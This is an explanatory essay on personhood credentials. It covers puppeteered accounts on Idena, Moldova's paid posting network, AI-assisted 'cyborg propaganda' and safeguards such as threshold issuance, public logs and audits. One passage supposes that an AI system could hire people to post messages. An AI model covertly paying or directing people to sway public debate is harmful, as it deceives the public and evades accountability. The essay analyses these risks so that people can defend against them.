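Newcomers needed an invitation and then had to pass a series of tests called validation ceremonies, held every one to three weeks, with longer gaps as the network grew. In each ceremony, participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed pictures chosen by another member in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Bots couldn't pass during the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, from August 2019 to May 2022. AI models have improved greatly since then, so a new scheme couldn't safely rely on such puzzles.

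Because everyone took the test at once, one person could rarely pass it for two accounts and almost never for three. The developers chose the hour and later set it at 15:00 UTC, which is midnight in Tokyo. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that the timing favours people in some time zones.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. The network locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could take a buyer's money, then use their own copy of the key to withdraw the stake, leaving the buyer with an unverified account. Buyers also had to pass the tests every few weeks to keep the account verified.

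### How the puppeteers worked

These protections made it more practical to pay a person repeatedly than to buy an account once. Ohlhaver and colleagues call the people who did this "puppeteers". A puppeteer held the account's key, collected its rewards and paid someone in local currency to take each test. Some participants used modified versions of Idena's software that hid the key from them, so they may not have known they had an account worth controlling.

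Puppeteers could make large profits. Between January 2020 and May 2022, the median reward was $14 per account per round, for about 15 minutes of work. At Russia's median wage, $2.18 an hour according to the study, that work cost about 55 cents. A puppeteer who paid that rate kept more than $13 of the median reward, and about a dollar in the worst round, when the reward was $1.60.

Puppeteers made little effort to hide, because Idena had no penalty for what they did. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people willing to take the tests for pay. Operators argued that they provided a service. Earning the full reward meant keeping a computer running continuously, updating software and exchanging the tokens, and many members were happy to leave this to someone else.

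Idena added watermarks to the puzzles to warn participants, but few people responded. In March 2021 it began letting accounts join a pool openly. A pool's operator could run one computer for all its accounts without needing their keys. This made pools easier to see and cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, while the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

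### How the study identified them

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand the 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that one operator held many people's keys, such as accounts in the same pool making transactions at the same moment or one after another. They also traced payments and found that accounts often sent the operator everything they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet done anything for them. Operators kept the pool's rewards or sent them to a cryptocurrency exchange. All 31 pools showed these patterns, with minor exceptions.

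The team then treated pools linked by payments as a single entity, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities made up less than 0.6% of the network's separate participants, but they controlled about 40% of its accounts and 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The network had peaked at 15,778 accounts that April, so the 23 entities held roughly 6,000 accounts and the largest held about 1,500.

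The evidence that operators held the keys is strong. The evidence that participants were puppets is more circumstantial, because a member who hands a key to a trusted friend leaves the same traces on the blockchain. Ohlhaver and colleagues rely partly on the absence of complaints and advertising. If thousands of people had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts, some would probably have complained about missing payments, and operators would have advertised. Instead, two operators with about 14% of all accounts said they paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part.

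Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens. These ties gave the team access to private messages, and bias in Idena's favour is not a serious worry because the findings are unfavourable to the project. The true share may be higher than 40%, because the team did not examine 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts each, which together held another 21.5% of the network.

#### Why the puppeteers did not take over

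Idena gave each pool one vote, however many accounts it had. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes, while people outside any pool had 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. An operator could have split a pool back into single accounts, each of which would have regained its vote after three rounds, but the study found no sign that anyone did this.

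With a majority of the votes, puppeteers could have chosen which identities the Idena network accepted. Whoever controls enough members of a scheme governed by its members can therefore become the issuer. Idena avoided this partly because operators had revealed their pools to save money. An operator who cared more about votes than rewards would have had good reason to keep the accounts separate.

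In May 2022, the remaining members voted to base rewards on the size of an account's stake as well as on being a person. The Indonesian operator, who ran one of the three largest entities, shut down the pool after further changes. Another of the three also disappeared. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on another personhood network.

The results don't transfer directly to Ines's scheme. Idena created the demand for rented people by paying for each account, but Ines's scheme pays her nothing for having a credential, so the demand would have to come from someone who wanted to influence a forum or a vote. But Ohlhaver and colleagues think, more generally, that an open trade in accounts, like the one in World credentials from Cambodia and Kenya, shows that a scheme has weak protections. If the scheme makes sales riskier, buyers may turn to puppeteering. World already lets the person who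 was scanned reclaim a sold credential, so a buyer has a reason to keep paying that person.

### People who post for pay

Puppeteers on Idena wanted rewards, but a campaign in Moldova used a similar structure to influence an election. Before the September 2025 parliamentary vote, a Russia-linked network recruited people through secret Telegram groups. *Russian-funded disinformation network exposed by BBC in Moldova* reports that a coordinator promised recruits about $170 a month, to be paid through a sanctioned Russian state bank.

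DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, describes the organisation in *Paid to post* (2025). Russian-speaking "curators" set each recruit a daily number of posts or comments and held audio calls at 8 p.m. Recruits sent links to their posts to a Telegram bot, which the curators used to work out payments. Recruits had to put the message in their own words, like and share one another's posts, and copy the hashtags exactly. Some hashtags were deliberately misspelled so that the curators could measure how far those hashtags spread.

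Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army*, an undercover investigation by a Moldovan newspaper, found that real activists ran a network of accounts under fake identities. DFRLab attributed 253 accounts to the network, which published 28,708 posts and drew about 55 million views, or some 1,900 per post. Those views may overstate its audience, since the activists promoted one another. The ruling party, the network's main target, kept its majority.

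A personhood credential would have done little to stop this network. By August 2025 it had about 200 recruits, and the accounts that DFRLab found included 173 on TikTok, 59 on Facebook and 16 on Instagram. The recruits could therefore have run all of these accounts with their own credentials, even if each credential allowed only one account per platform.

The recruits' posts didn't necessarily reflect their opinions either. When the election commission refused to register parties linked to Ilan Shor, the exiled politician the network had supported, curators moved at least some recruits to another party and told them to delete their earlier posts.

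### Cyborg propaganda

AI reduces the work that organisers need from each person. UNN's *Russian fake news network wants to influence Moldovan elections* reports that in the Moldovan campaign, the BBC's undercover reporter and 34 other recruits learned in online seminars to write posts, sometimes with ChatGPT.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for a more automated version, in which many verified people post messages that AI writes for them on a central organiser's instructions. The organiser enters a message in a coordination app, or lets an AI system that monitors social media suggest one. AI then rewrites the message for each user, using their background and past posts to imitate their style. The user approves the text and posts it. The app measures the response and adjusts the next round.

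Suppose Ines installs an app from a party she supports. One evening it sends her a comment against a tax bill, written in a style close to her own, and she posts it to the forum with two taps. The forum's software checks her nullifier and finds nothing wrong, because she is a real person with one account and she chose to post. The same is true of 5,000 other users of the app who post that evening. The forum can tell from their credentials that they are different people, but not whether they formed their views or wrote their comments independently.

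Requiring proof that people write their own posts would not solve this. Kunst and colleagues point out that small edits can remove a watermark from AI-written text, and that some freely available models add none. Checks on typing or pasting would burden people who need AI to write in a second language. Existing rules also leave gaps. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed. An organiser may argue that a user's quick approval counts as review.

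#### How much of this already exists

Kunst and colleagues give examples of tools that have parts of such a system, and at least one that comes close to having all of it. Act.IL, an app active until 2022, organised volunteers to promote pro-Israel messages, but it mostly predates modern AI. Greenfly, a commercial tool, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles political targets and generates messages at scale, with campaigns aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election.

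The closest match is LogiVote, which writes a different comment for each user to post on their own account. It has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. RentAHuman.ai lets AI systems hire people for tasks, so an AI could in principle pay someone to post. Kunst and colleagues don't measure whether any of these tools changed opinions, and they say their case for regulation doesn't depend on whether they did.

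Kunst and colleagues also take seriously the argument that such apps help ordinary people. A residents' group that opposes a company's project may go unnoticed beside the company's advertising, and the apps could help members who struggle to write express views they already hold. Kunst and colleagues compare this to a union, but think the comparison would hold only if small groups had equal access to the tools, users could see who was behind a message and change it substantially, and the operator had to identify itself. They conclude that the commercial tools meet none of these conditions, and propose making the operators register like political action committees, the American groups that must disclose their campaign funding.

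Finding people is harder than writing messages, so some campaigns ask users to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours. The campaigns can match these reports with voter registers to find recruits. Personhood credentials would make real people even more valuable to organisers, who could no longer use bots in their place.

### Organisers compared with issuers

An organiser and an issuer can each make many accounts repeat one message, but they face different limits. The table uses the largest operations for which there are figures, and the examples above.

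| Who has the influence | Number of accounts | What limits growth | How outsiders could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest issuer | 10,000 in the earlier example | Fear of exposure | An insider talks, or an audit finds more credentials than people |
| Largest puppeteer on Idena | About 1,500 | Finding and paying people | Public payment records |
| Moldovan network | 253 accounts, about 200 recruits | Pay, training and supervision | Reporters join as recruits |
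| Coordination app | 5,000 in the example from Kunst and colleagues | Number of willing supporters | Anyone installs the app |

Labour made the Moldovan model expensive, since 10,000 recruits at $170 a month each would cost $1.7 million a month. The same number of puppets on the Idena model, each earning 55 cents every three weeks, would cost an organiser about $95,000 a year if AI wrote the posts. Supporters who use a party's app for free might cost almost nothing after the party recruited them, and an issuer with false credentials has no recruits to pay.

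Organisers are easier to expose because they must recruit strangers. If each person had the 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of leaking assumed earlier, the 200 Moldovan recruits would have had an 82% chance of keeping the secret for a year, but journalists exposed the operation by applying to join. Puppets are less likely to expose their organiser, since many know only that someone pays them to pass a test. Investigators traced Idena's puppeteers through payments on a public blockchain. Holders of ordinary credentials would not leave that record. A campaign that rented credentials like Ines's could pay people in cash, and the forum would see only separate pseudonyms.

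Stricter credentials increase an organiser's influence as well as the issuer's. If a party persuaded 20,000 real supporters to post through an app, it would have twice as many accounts as the issuer had in the earlier worked example, without renting any credentials.

All 20,000 supporters would be real, and a petition could correctly count their signatures. On Ines's forum, the same accounts could still mislead her because one organiser had decided what they would say.

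## Safeguards and how to test them

Safeguards can limit only the powers a party gains by being the issuer: creating false credentials, refusing real people, tracing accounts, choosing which services and AI agents take part, and lowering the standing of everyone without a credential. They would not stop a party from getting 20,000 real supporters to post its message. Adler and colleagues recommend third-party audits and open-source software, but they leave open how people with no training in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises. Auditors also need evidence to examine, and several of the safeguards are useful mainly because they produce it.

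### Splitting the signing key

Threshold issuance, which splits the signing key among several bodies, stops any one of them from creating a false credential alone. In the usual method, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each body knows one other point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it and therefore the key, but two points leave every key possible. The bodies can sign without reassembling the key, because each can use its own point to compute part of the signature.

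This now takes little communication. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot*, describe a version for BBS+, a type of signature common in anonymous credentials. The bodies exchange two rounds of messages, with about 2 kilobytes of communication each, and signing succeeds if enough of them behave honestly to meet the threshold.

Suppose a court registry, a statistics office, a university, a bank and a consumer group each hold a share, and any three together can issue. If each had an independent 1% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that three or more would cheat that year would be about 1 in 100,000. The arrangement also limits the power to refuse people, because three bodies would have to refuse Ines to keep her out. In her scheme the issuer keeps a list instead of signing credentials, so three of the bodies would sign each new version of the list's root.

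The bodies must also be independent in practice, which is harder to arrange than the cryptography. One government might appoint the heads of all five. If the enrolment office forwards a file stating that Ines exists, and the others sign without checking, the office can still invent people by itself. If the others do check, they will see her documents, so her tax number may end up in five databases instead of one.

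A reviewer can ask two of the five bodies to issue a test credential and confirm that services reject it. The reviewer should also find out how the bodies created the key, since a single organisation that generated it and handed out the shares could have kept a copy. It also helps to look at each body's record of rejected applications, because a body that has co-signed 30 million credentials without rejecting one is probably not checking them.

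### Checking enrolment independently

Independent checks at enrolment limit how many false credentials enter the system. Observers could visit enrolment offices unannounced, count the people who complete enrolment, and compare that count with the number of entries the office added that day.

If the earlier issuer, which added about 27 false entries a day, spread them across 200 offices with no more than one per office each day, about 13.5% of offices would have one extra entry on any given day. Observers who checked 20 office-days at random would find at least one mismatch about 19 times out of 20. The issuer could blame a single mismatch on a miscount, but it would struggle to explain several that all showed too many credentials.

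This requires the public list to record which office added each entry. That need not weaken Ines's privacy at the forum, because her proof hides which entry is hers. But the issuer could avoid the observers by attributing its false entries to online enrolment, so online enrolment needs a separate check.

Reviewers can also send test applicants who already hold a credential, or who carry forged papers, and publish how many get through. This measures how well the issuer catches fraud by outsiders, but not whether the issuer is honest, because a dishonest issuer also has reason to catch other people's fakes.

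Evidence could also come from people the holder knows. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines credentials from trusted authorities with "relationship credentials" that people issue to one another. An invented person would then need acquaintances, but the issuer could have its invented people vouch for each other, as in the vouching networks. A service would therefore have to require relationships with people who had enrolled elsewhere, which would shut out some newcomers and people who live alone.

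### A public log of every credential

*Credential Issuance Transparency* (2024) adapts the public logs that exposed false web certificates. For each credential, the issuer publishes a random number n, a hash that combines n with the person's identifier, and a hash of the credential:

n,   H(n, identifier),   H(credential)

Ines's phone downloads the new entries, combines each n with her identifier, and looks for a match. If it finds a match for a credential she doesn't have, someone has obtained one in her name. Services reject any credential without a log entry, so the issuer can't create a usable credential without logging it.

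Each entry takes 96 bytes. If 30 million people renewed once a year, Ines's phone would download about 8 megabytes a day.

The log catches an issuer that impersonates a real person, because that person can notice the entry, but not one that invents a person, because there is no victim. *Credential Issuance Transparency* describes an issuer that makes up an identifier, creates a credential for it and logs it correctly. That credential works like a genuine one at services that use it only to learn something general about the holder.

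The design also has two privacy problems for a personhood credential. First, holders show the same log entry each time they use a credential, so services can connect those uses. The proposed remedy is for holders to prove that a valid entry exists somewhere in the log without revealing which one, much as Ines's app already does. Second, the issuer knows the identifier from which it derives the holder's pseudonyms, so it could work out her pseudonym at every service.

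Using a resident's tax number for the log and her own secret for the nullifiers could avoid this, but it would expose her tax number. Because n is public, a nine-digit tax number has only a billion possible values, and ordinary hardware can test about 3 million a second, anyone could find the number behind an entry in under six minutes. The state would have to give every resident a long random identifier for the log, including those who haven't enrolled, because a dishonest issuer could most easily enrol them without their knowledge.

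Public records can reveal faults that official audits miss. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, analysed the public repository of certificates for Estonia's identity cards. In some cases the manufacturer had generated private keys outside the card's chip, violating the security requirements, and had put copies of one key into different people's cards, which allowed those people to impersonate each other. According to the University of Tartu, Parsovs described the cards' security certification as "just a formality". This research relied on readable certificates, but the log that protects Ines replaces them with random-looking numbers.

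A reviewer can test the log by presenting an unlogged credential to a service. The reviewer should also download the log from several places and compare the copies, because a dishonest log operator might show different versions to different people.

### What Estonia's access log would catch

Since 2017, according to e-Estonia, Estonia has let anyone with an electronic identity log in to the state portal and see who has queried their data. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that this tool, the Data Tracker, showed that many institutions' systems were making illegal automatic queries. A patient with no recent appointments might see that doctors had opened their records. Passing on data in this way would bring a fine of €1,200 for an individual and €32,000 for an organisation.

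The tracker has gaps. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that the owner of each database must build its own connection to the tracker. A research outline, the University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, lists possible limits, such as not showing which data fields someone read or which employee read them. Keppi (2025), an official at the data protection authority, wrote in *answer to request* that Estonia has no single rule on how long institutions must keep such logs.

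Officials could also reach sensitive data through a new enforcement register. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that government agencies used it to make tens of thousands of bank inquiries between January 2024 and February 2025. The register had automatically given access to every agency authorised under the systems it replaced. ERR News' *Newspaper editorials* adds that the agencies had no legal basis for viewing the accounts and that account holders never learned of it. Only an inspection by the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official, uncovered this.

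A similar log for a credential scheme would show Ines each time the issuer used her tax number, which would be a good way to catch enrolments in the names of real people. Suppose a state obtained 10,000 credentials by using the tax numbers of adults who had never applied. If only 1% of those adults checked the log that year, 100 people would find an enrolment they hadn't made.

The log would miss credentials for invented or dead people, because nobody would log in to check them. It would also miss anything the issuer left out, since the issuer would supply the entries. It could not show how the issuer's accounts behaved on a forum. If it recorded where people used their credentials, it would create the record that unlinkable pseudonymity is supposed to prevent.

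### Counting credentials against the population

One test is to compare the number of credentials with the number of people. Porcelli notes that issuers can publish how many people have enrolled without naming anyone, so holders lose almost no privacy.

Suppose a country has 50 million adults and 60% of them have enrolled, so there should be 30 million valid credentials. If the issuer adds 10,000 false ones, apparent enrolment rises from 60% to 60.02%. The issuer could add 20 million false credentials before the total exceeded the number of adults and anyone could tell from the count alone that something was wrong.

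An independent survey would narrow the gap. If researchers asked 10,000 randomly chosen adults whether they had enrolled, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, or 500,000 people. The survey could expose a million false credentials but not 10,000. Measuring enrolment to within 10,000 people would require questioning nearly 16 million adults.

The count is more useful where nearly everyone has enrolled. At 98% enrolment, only a million places are empty. But a state might reach 98% by making life difficult for people without a credential, which would strengthen its power to refuse someone a credential.

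Counting credentials in smaller groups also makes excess credentials easier to spot. If a district has 4,000 adults and the issuer reports 4,300 credentials there, someone should investigate. This works best when the issuer publishes totals by district but services never learn a holder's district, because a holder is much easier to identify among 4,000 people than among 30 million.

### Rechecking a random sample

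Election monitors have long had to check official lists for invented people. A guide to monitoring voter registration from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American nonprofit that supports elections abroad, covers two kinds of field test (NDI, 2001). In a "list-to-people" test, monitors pick names from the voter list and try to find the people, which exposes invented voters. In a "people-to-list" test, they pick people and look for them on the list, which exposes wrongful exclusion. ACE Project's *auditing of the voter list* recommends such tests alongside reviews of the registration process and its computer systems.

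The people-to-list test is easy to run on personhood credentials, because researchers can ask a random sample of adults whether the issuer turned them away. The list-to-people test is harder, because the list contains random-looking numbers instead of names.

Suppose an auditor could nevertheless call in the holders of randomly chosen credentials, and that 0.1% of all credentials are false. The chance that 3,000 checks would include no false credential is

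0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the sample would include at least one about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs about three divided by the false share. For 10,000 false credentials among 30 million, or one in 3,000, that is about 9,000 checks. The size of the country hardly matters.

But a false credential in the sample belongs to nobody, so it looks the same as a real holder who didn't respond. If 10% of real holders don't respond, the non-responses in the sample of 3,000 will include about 300 real people who were ill, abroad or not interested, and about three false credentials. The false credentials raise the non-response rate from 10% to about 10.09%, which no auditor would notice.

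The auditor can follow up on credentials that got no response. If each of two more rounds reached 90% of the real holders still missing, about three real holders would remain alongside the three false credentials. People who ignore one invitation are more likely than others to ignore the next, so more rounds or home visits might be necessary. Cancelling every credential that got no response to the first invitation would remove the false ones, but it would also lock out 100 real people for each false credential.

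A dishonest issuer could send stand-ins, and would need only three for this sample. If it chose them from the 20 million adults who had never enrolled, even a fingerprint comparison would find no duplicate. The auditor should therefore choose the sample in a way the issuer can't predict, give holders little time to respond, and ask for evidence from a source other than the issuer. Using stand-ins would also risk exposing the issuer, because any of them might talk.

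Officials may resist audits. In 2013 NDI published a critical audit of Cambodia's voter list. *NDI defends audit of Cambodia's voter rolls* (Freeman, 2013) reports that the country's election authority questioned the findings and demanded the names of the people interviewed. An auditor of credentials should have a legal right to keep such names from the issuer.

### Where rechecks and appeals conflict with pseudonymity

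A recheck doesn't have to expose Ines's forum account. The auditor could publish the sampled commitments, and her app could tell her that hers was among them. At the appointment, she would prove that she knew the secret behind her commitment without revealing the secret. The auditor would learn which entry was hers but couldn't compute her nullifiers.

Ines's issuer kept no link between her and her commitment, so it can't send her an invitation and has to hope that she opens the app. Keeping her address would bring a better response, but it would also let the issuer cancel her credential at will.

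Investigators would also rather check suspicious accounts than a random sample. Suppose 500 forum accounts post nearly identical comments in favour of a new law. The forum could require the person behind each account to appear in person or lose it. Any real dissidents among the users would have to link their faces to their posts. If they stayed away, their accounts would look the same as those with false credentials.

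Removing an entry can leak information too. If the issuer cancels one commitment on Tuesday and one forum account fails its next check on Wednesday, the forum can guess that both belong to the same person. Cancelling entries in monthly batches makes this harder.

Appeals are simplest for people the issuer refused at the desk. Ines, for example, has no pseudonym yet, so she can take her documents to an independent body that can order her enrolment. This limits the issuer's power to refuse people, with little downside beyond showing the documents to a second body.

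It is much harder when the clerk says her tax number has already been used. A thief may have used it, the issuer may have used it, or the clerk may be lying. Nobody can find the earlier entry to cancel it. If the appeal body grants her a credential, there may be two for one tax number. If it refuses, she may be locked out because of somebody else's fraud.

Adler and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for lost credentials. If replacement is easy, stolen credentials are worth less, but if it is too easy, the issuer can't limit each person to one credential. A dishonest issuer could also pass off extra entries as replacements. Reviewers should therefore ask how many replacements the issuer has made and whether another body approved them.

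Some designs ease the conflict. *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each time a person uses a credential, their device produces an encrypted copy of their identity. Opening the copy requires evidence of misuse, and law enforcement, a court and a privacy organisation each have a separate role in the process. Even if the police and the court colluded, the privacy organisation could detect the abuse and block further use. The scheme adds 13–16% to the computation on the person's device.

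The method was designed for people who lend out their credentials, but it could also help investigators examine those 500 accounts. If several of the identities had no birth record or tax history, investigators would have evidence against the issuer. A similar arrangement could protect a sealed record linking each commitment to its tax number, which the three bodies would open only when a holder appealed.

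However, it weakens the strict promise that nobody can ever connect a person's pseudonyms. Where the state is the issuer, the police and the courts also belong to the state, so the privacy organisation is the only outsider. A reviewer should ask who appoints and funds that organisation, and whether it has ever refused a request.

### Short expiry

If credentials expire every three months, a replacement issued after an appeal can overlap with the old one for at most three months. Expiry also limits how long a stolen or rented credential can be used. It does little to stop an issuer from creating false credentials, because the issuer can easily renew them itself. Expiry mainly helps against a dishonest issuer after someone has caught it, because services can then refuse the next batch.

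Frequent renewal also means more wrongful refusals. Thirty million holders renewing every three months would make 120 million renewals a year. If 0.5% failed by mistake, there would be 600,000 wrongful lockouts, compared with 150,000 under annual renewal. Pankova and Vakarjuk (2025), in *Credential Revocation Assisted by a Covertly Corrupted Server*, note that short-lived credentials can be inconvenient and propose a separate service that can cancel a credential at any time. This removes the need for frequent renewal but gives whoever controls the service a quicker way to exclude people.

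The problem grows when a service requires credentials from several issuers. In *Differential Trust* (2026), a holder can combine credentials from several authorities, but each must be up to date for the current period. Ines could lose access if one of her issuers is slow to renew its credential.

Some short-lived credentials also put privacy at risk. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) discusses single-use credentials, which a standard for mobile driving licences recommends. Services can't link one use to another, but the issuer signed each credential and can identify the holder if a service cooperates. *Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler problem in the batches of one-time credentials planned for the EU's digital identity wallet. An issuer could alter them so that a service with a short secret key could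 identify people, and the holders couldn't detect the change. The paper offers lightweight fixes.

To test expiry, a reviewer can present last period's credential and see whether services reject it. The issuer should also publish how many people fail to renew in each region. A sudden drop in renewals in a region that votes for the opposition would deserve an explanation.

### Caps on accounts from each issuer

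Where a service accepts several issuers, the accounts that each one allows a person add up. Porcelli gives the general limit:

accounts per person ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …

Here k₁ is the number of accounts the first issuer allows each person, and so on. If three issuers allow one, one and three accounts, a person can open five.

This holds only if every issuer is honest and recognises each person when they return. Porcelli's scheme recognises people by a pseudonym that their wallet generates for the issuer, but current wallet designs let people delete that pseudonym and get another. A reviewer can test this by collecting a full allowance, deleting the pseudonym and trying to collect a second allowance.

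A limit on accounts per person doesn't stop an issuer from creating accounts for invented people, so a service could also cap the number of accounts it admits from each issuer. If Ines's forum admitted at most 500 new accounts a month from any one issuer, an issuer with 10,000 false credentials would need at least 20 months to use them all there. The cap would be most useful on small forums, which are easier to dominate.

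The drawback is that real people may have to wait, and the issuer could fill the places with its own accounts first. A less restrictive version would let everyone in but limit how many new accounts from each issuer could vote in a poll or appear in a trending list.

Either version requires the service to know which issuer vouched for an account, which may reveal the holder's country. Some credential schemes hide the issuer for this reason. Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials*, point out that hiding the issuer also lets a dishonest one deny responsibility. They propose including an encrypted copy of the issuer's identity, which a designated authority can reveal after fraud. That would help an investigator identify the dishonest issuer, but the forum still couldn't count accounts by issuer as they arrived.

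Services that use caps should publish how many accounts use each issuer's credentials. If an issuer covers 30% of adults but 60% of the new members in a debate about digital identity law used its credentials, outsiders would have reason to look more closely.

Caps do not affect an issuer's power to choose which services can use its credentials, but a published root like the one in Ines's scheme removes that power. Caps also do not stop services from hiding people who have no credential. Only the services or a law can prevent that.

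### A ban on official sockpuppets

A state could make it a crime for officials to influence the public through sockpuppets, which are accounts run under a false persona. Unlike the technical safeguards, this ban could cover employees who post under orders, contractors, and people who rent out their credentials, as well as accounts with no person behind them.

As South Korea showed, a ban isn't enough by itself, and a full inquiry may have to wait for a change of government. A ban therefore needs a time limit for prosecution longer than one government's term, and a prosecutor the government can't dismiss.

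The penalty should also fall on the person who gave the order. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for the US Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda. The agency had written a message in favour of its clean water policy and used a tool called Thunderclap to have supporters post it, without telling their followers who wrote it. The auditors based their finding on limits on how agencies may spend public money, and told the agency to report the breach to the president and Congress. An official with a chance to influence an election may well accept the risk of a critical report.

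The ban would need an exemption for undercover police, which a government could apply too broadly, so an independent body should approve each use and publish the total. Civil servants should remain free to post their own opinions, so the offence should depend on orders, payment or the use of official resources. If investigators had to unmask accounts to enforce the ban, enforcement would conflict with pseudonymity, as auditing does.

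It is hard to tell whether such a ban works, because a year without prosecutions could mean that nobody broke the law or that nobody investigated. There would be better evidence if an inspector had examined the agencies' spending on AI models and bulk internet addresses, and if staff had reported violations without losing their jobs. A private issuer's contract with each service could forbid false credentials and set damages for issuing them, so the issuer would lose more money if it were caught.

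### A checklist for a proposal

| Question | Fact to look for |
|---|---|
| Can one organisation create a credential alone? | Services reject a test credential signed by too few bodies, and each body can show applications it rejected. |
| Can the issuer trace holders? | The holder's own device creates the secret, and outsiders can confirm that the published code matches the app. |
| Does every credential appear in a public log? | Services reject an unlogged test credential, and copies of the log from different places match. |
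| Do enrolments match people? | Observers' counts on unannounced visits equal the number of entries those offices added. |
| Has an outsider rechecked a random sample? | The auditor chose the sample and published how many holders never responded, even after follow-up. |
| Can a refused person appeal? | An independent body has ordered enrolments against the issuer's wishes, and publishes refusals, replacements and waiting times. |
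| Do old credentials stop working? | Services reject an expired test credential, and the issuer publishes failed renewals by region. |
| Can a service limit one issuer? | The service publishes accounts by issuer, and a tester can't exceed the limit by deleting a pseudonym. |
| Does a service need the issuer's permission? | A reviewer's test site can check a credential without registering. |
| What do people without a credential lose? | Identical test posts from verified and unverified accounts reach similar numbers of people. |
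| Is covert official posting a crime? | The law names a penalty, covers contractors, and gives an independent prosecutor access to agency files. |
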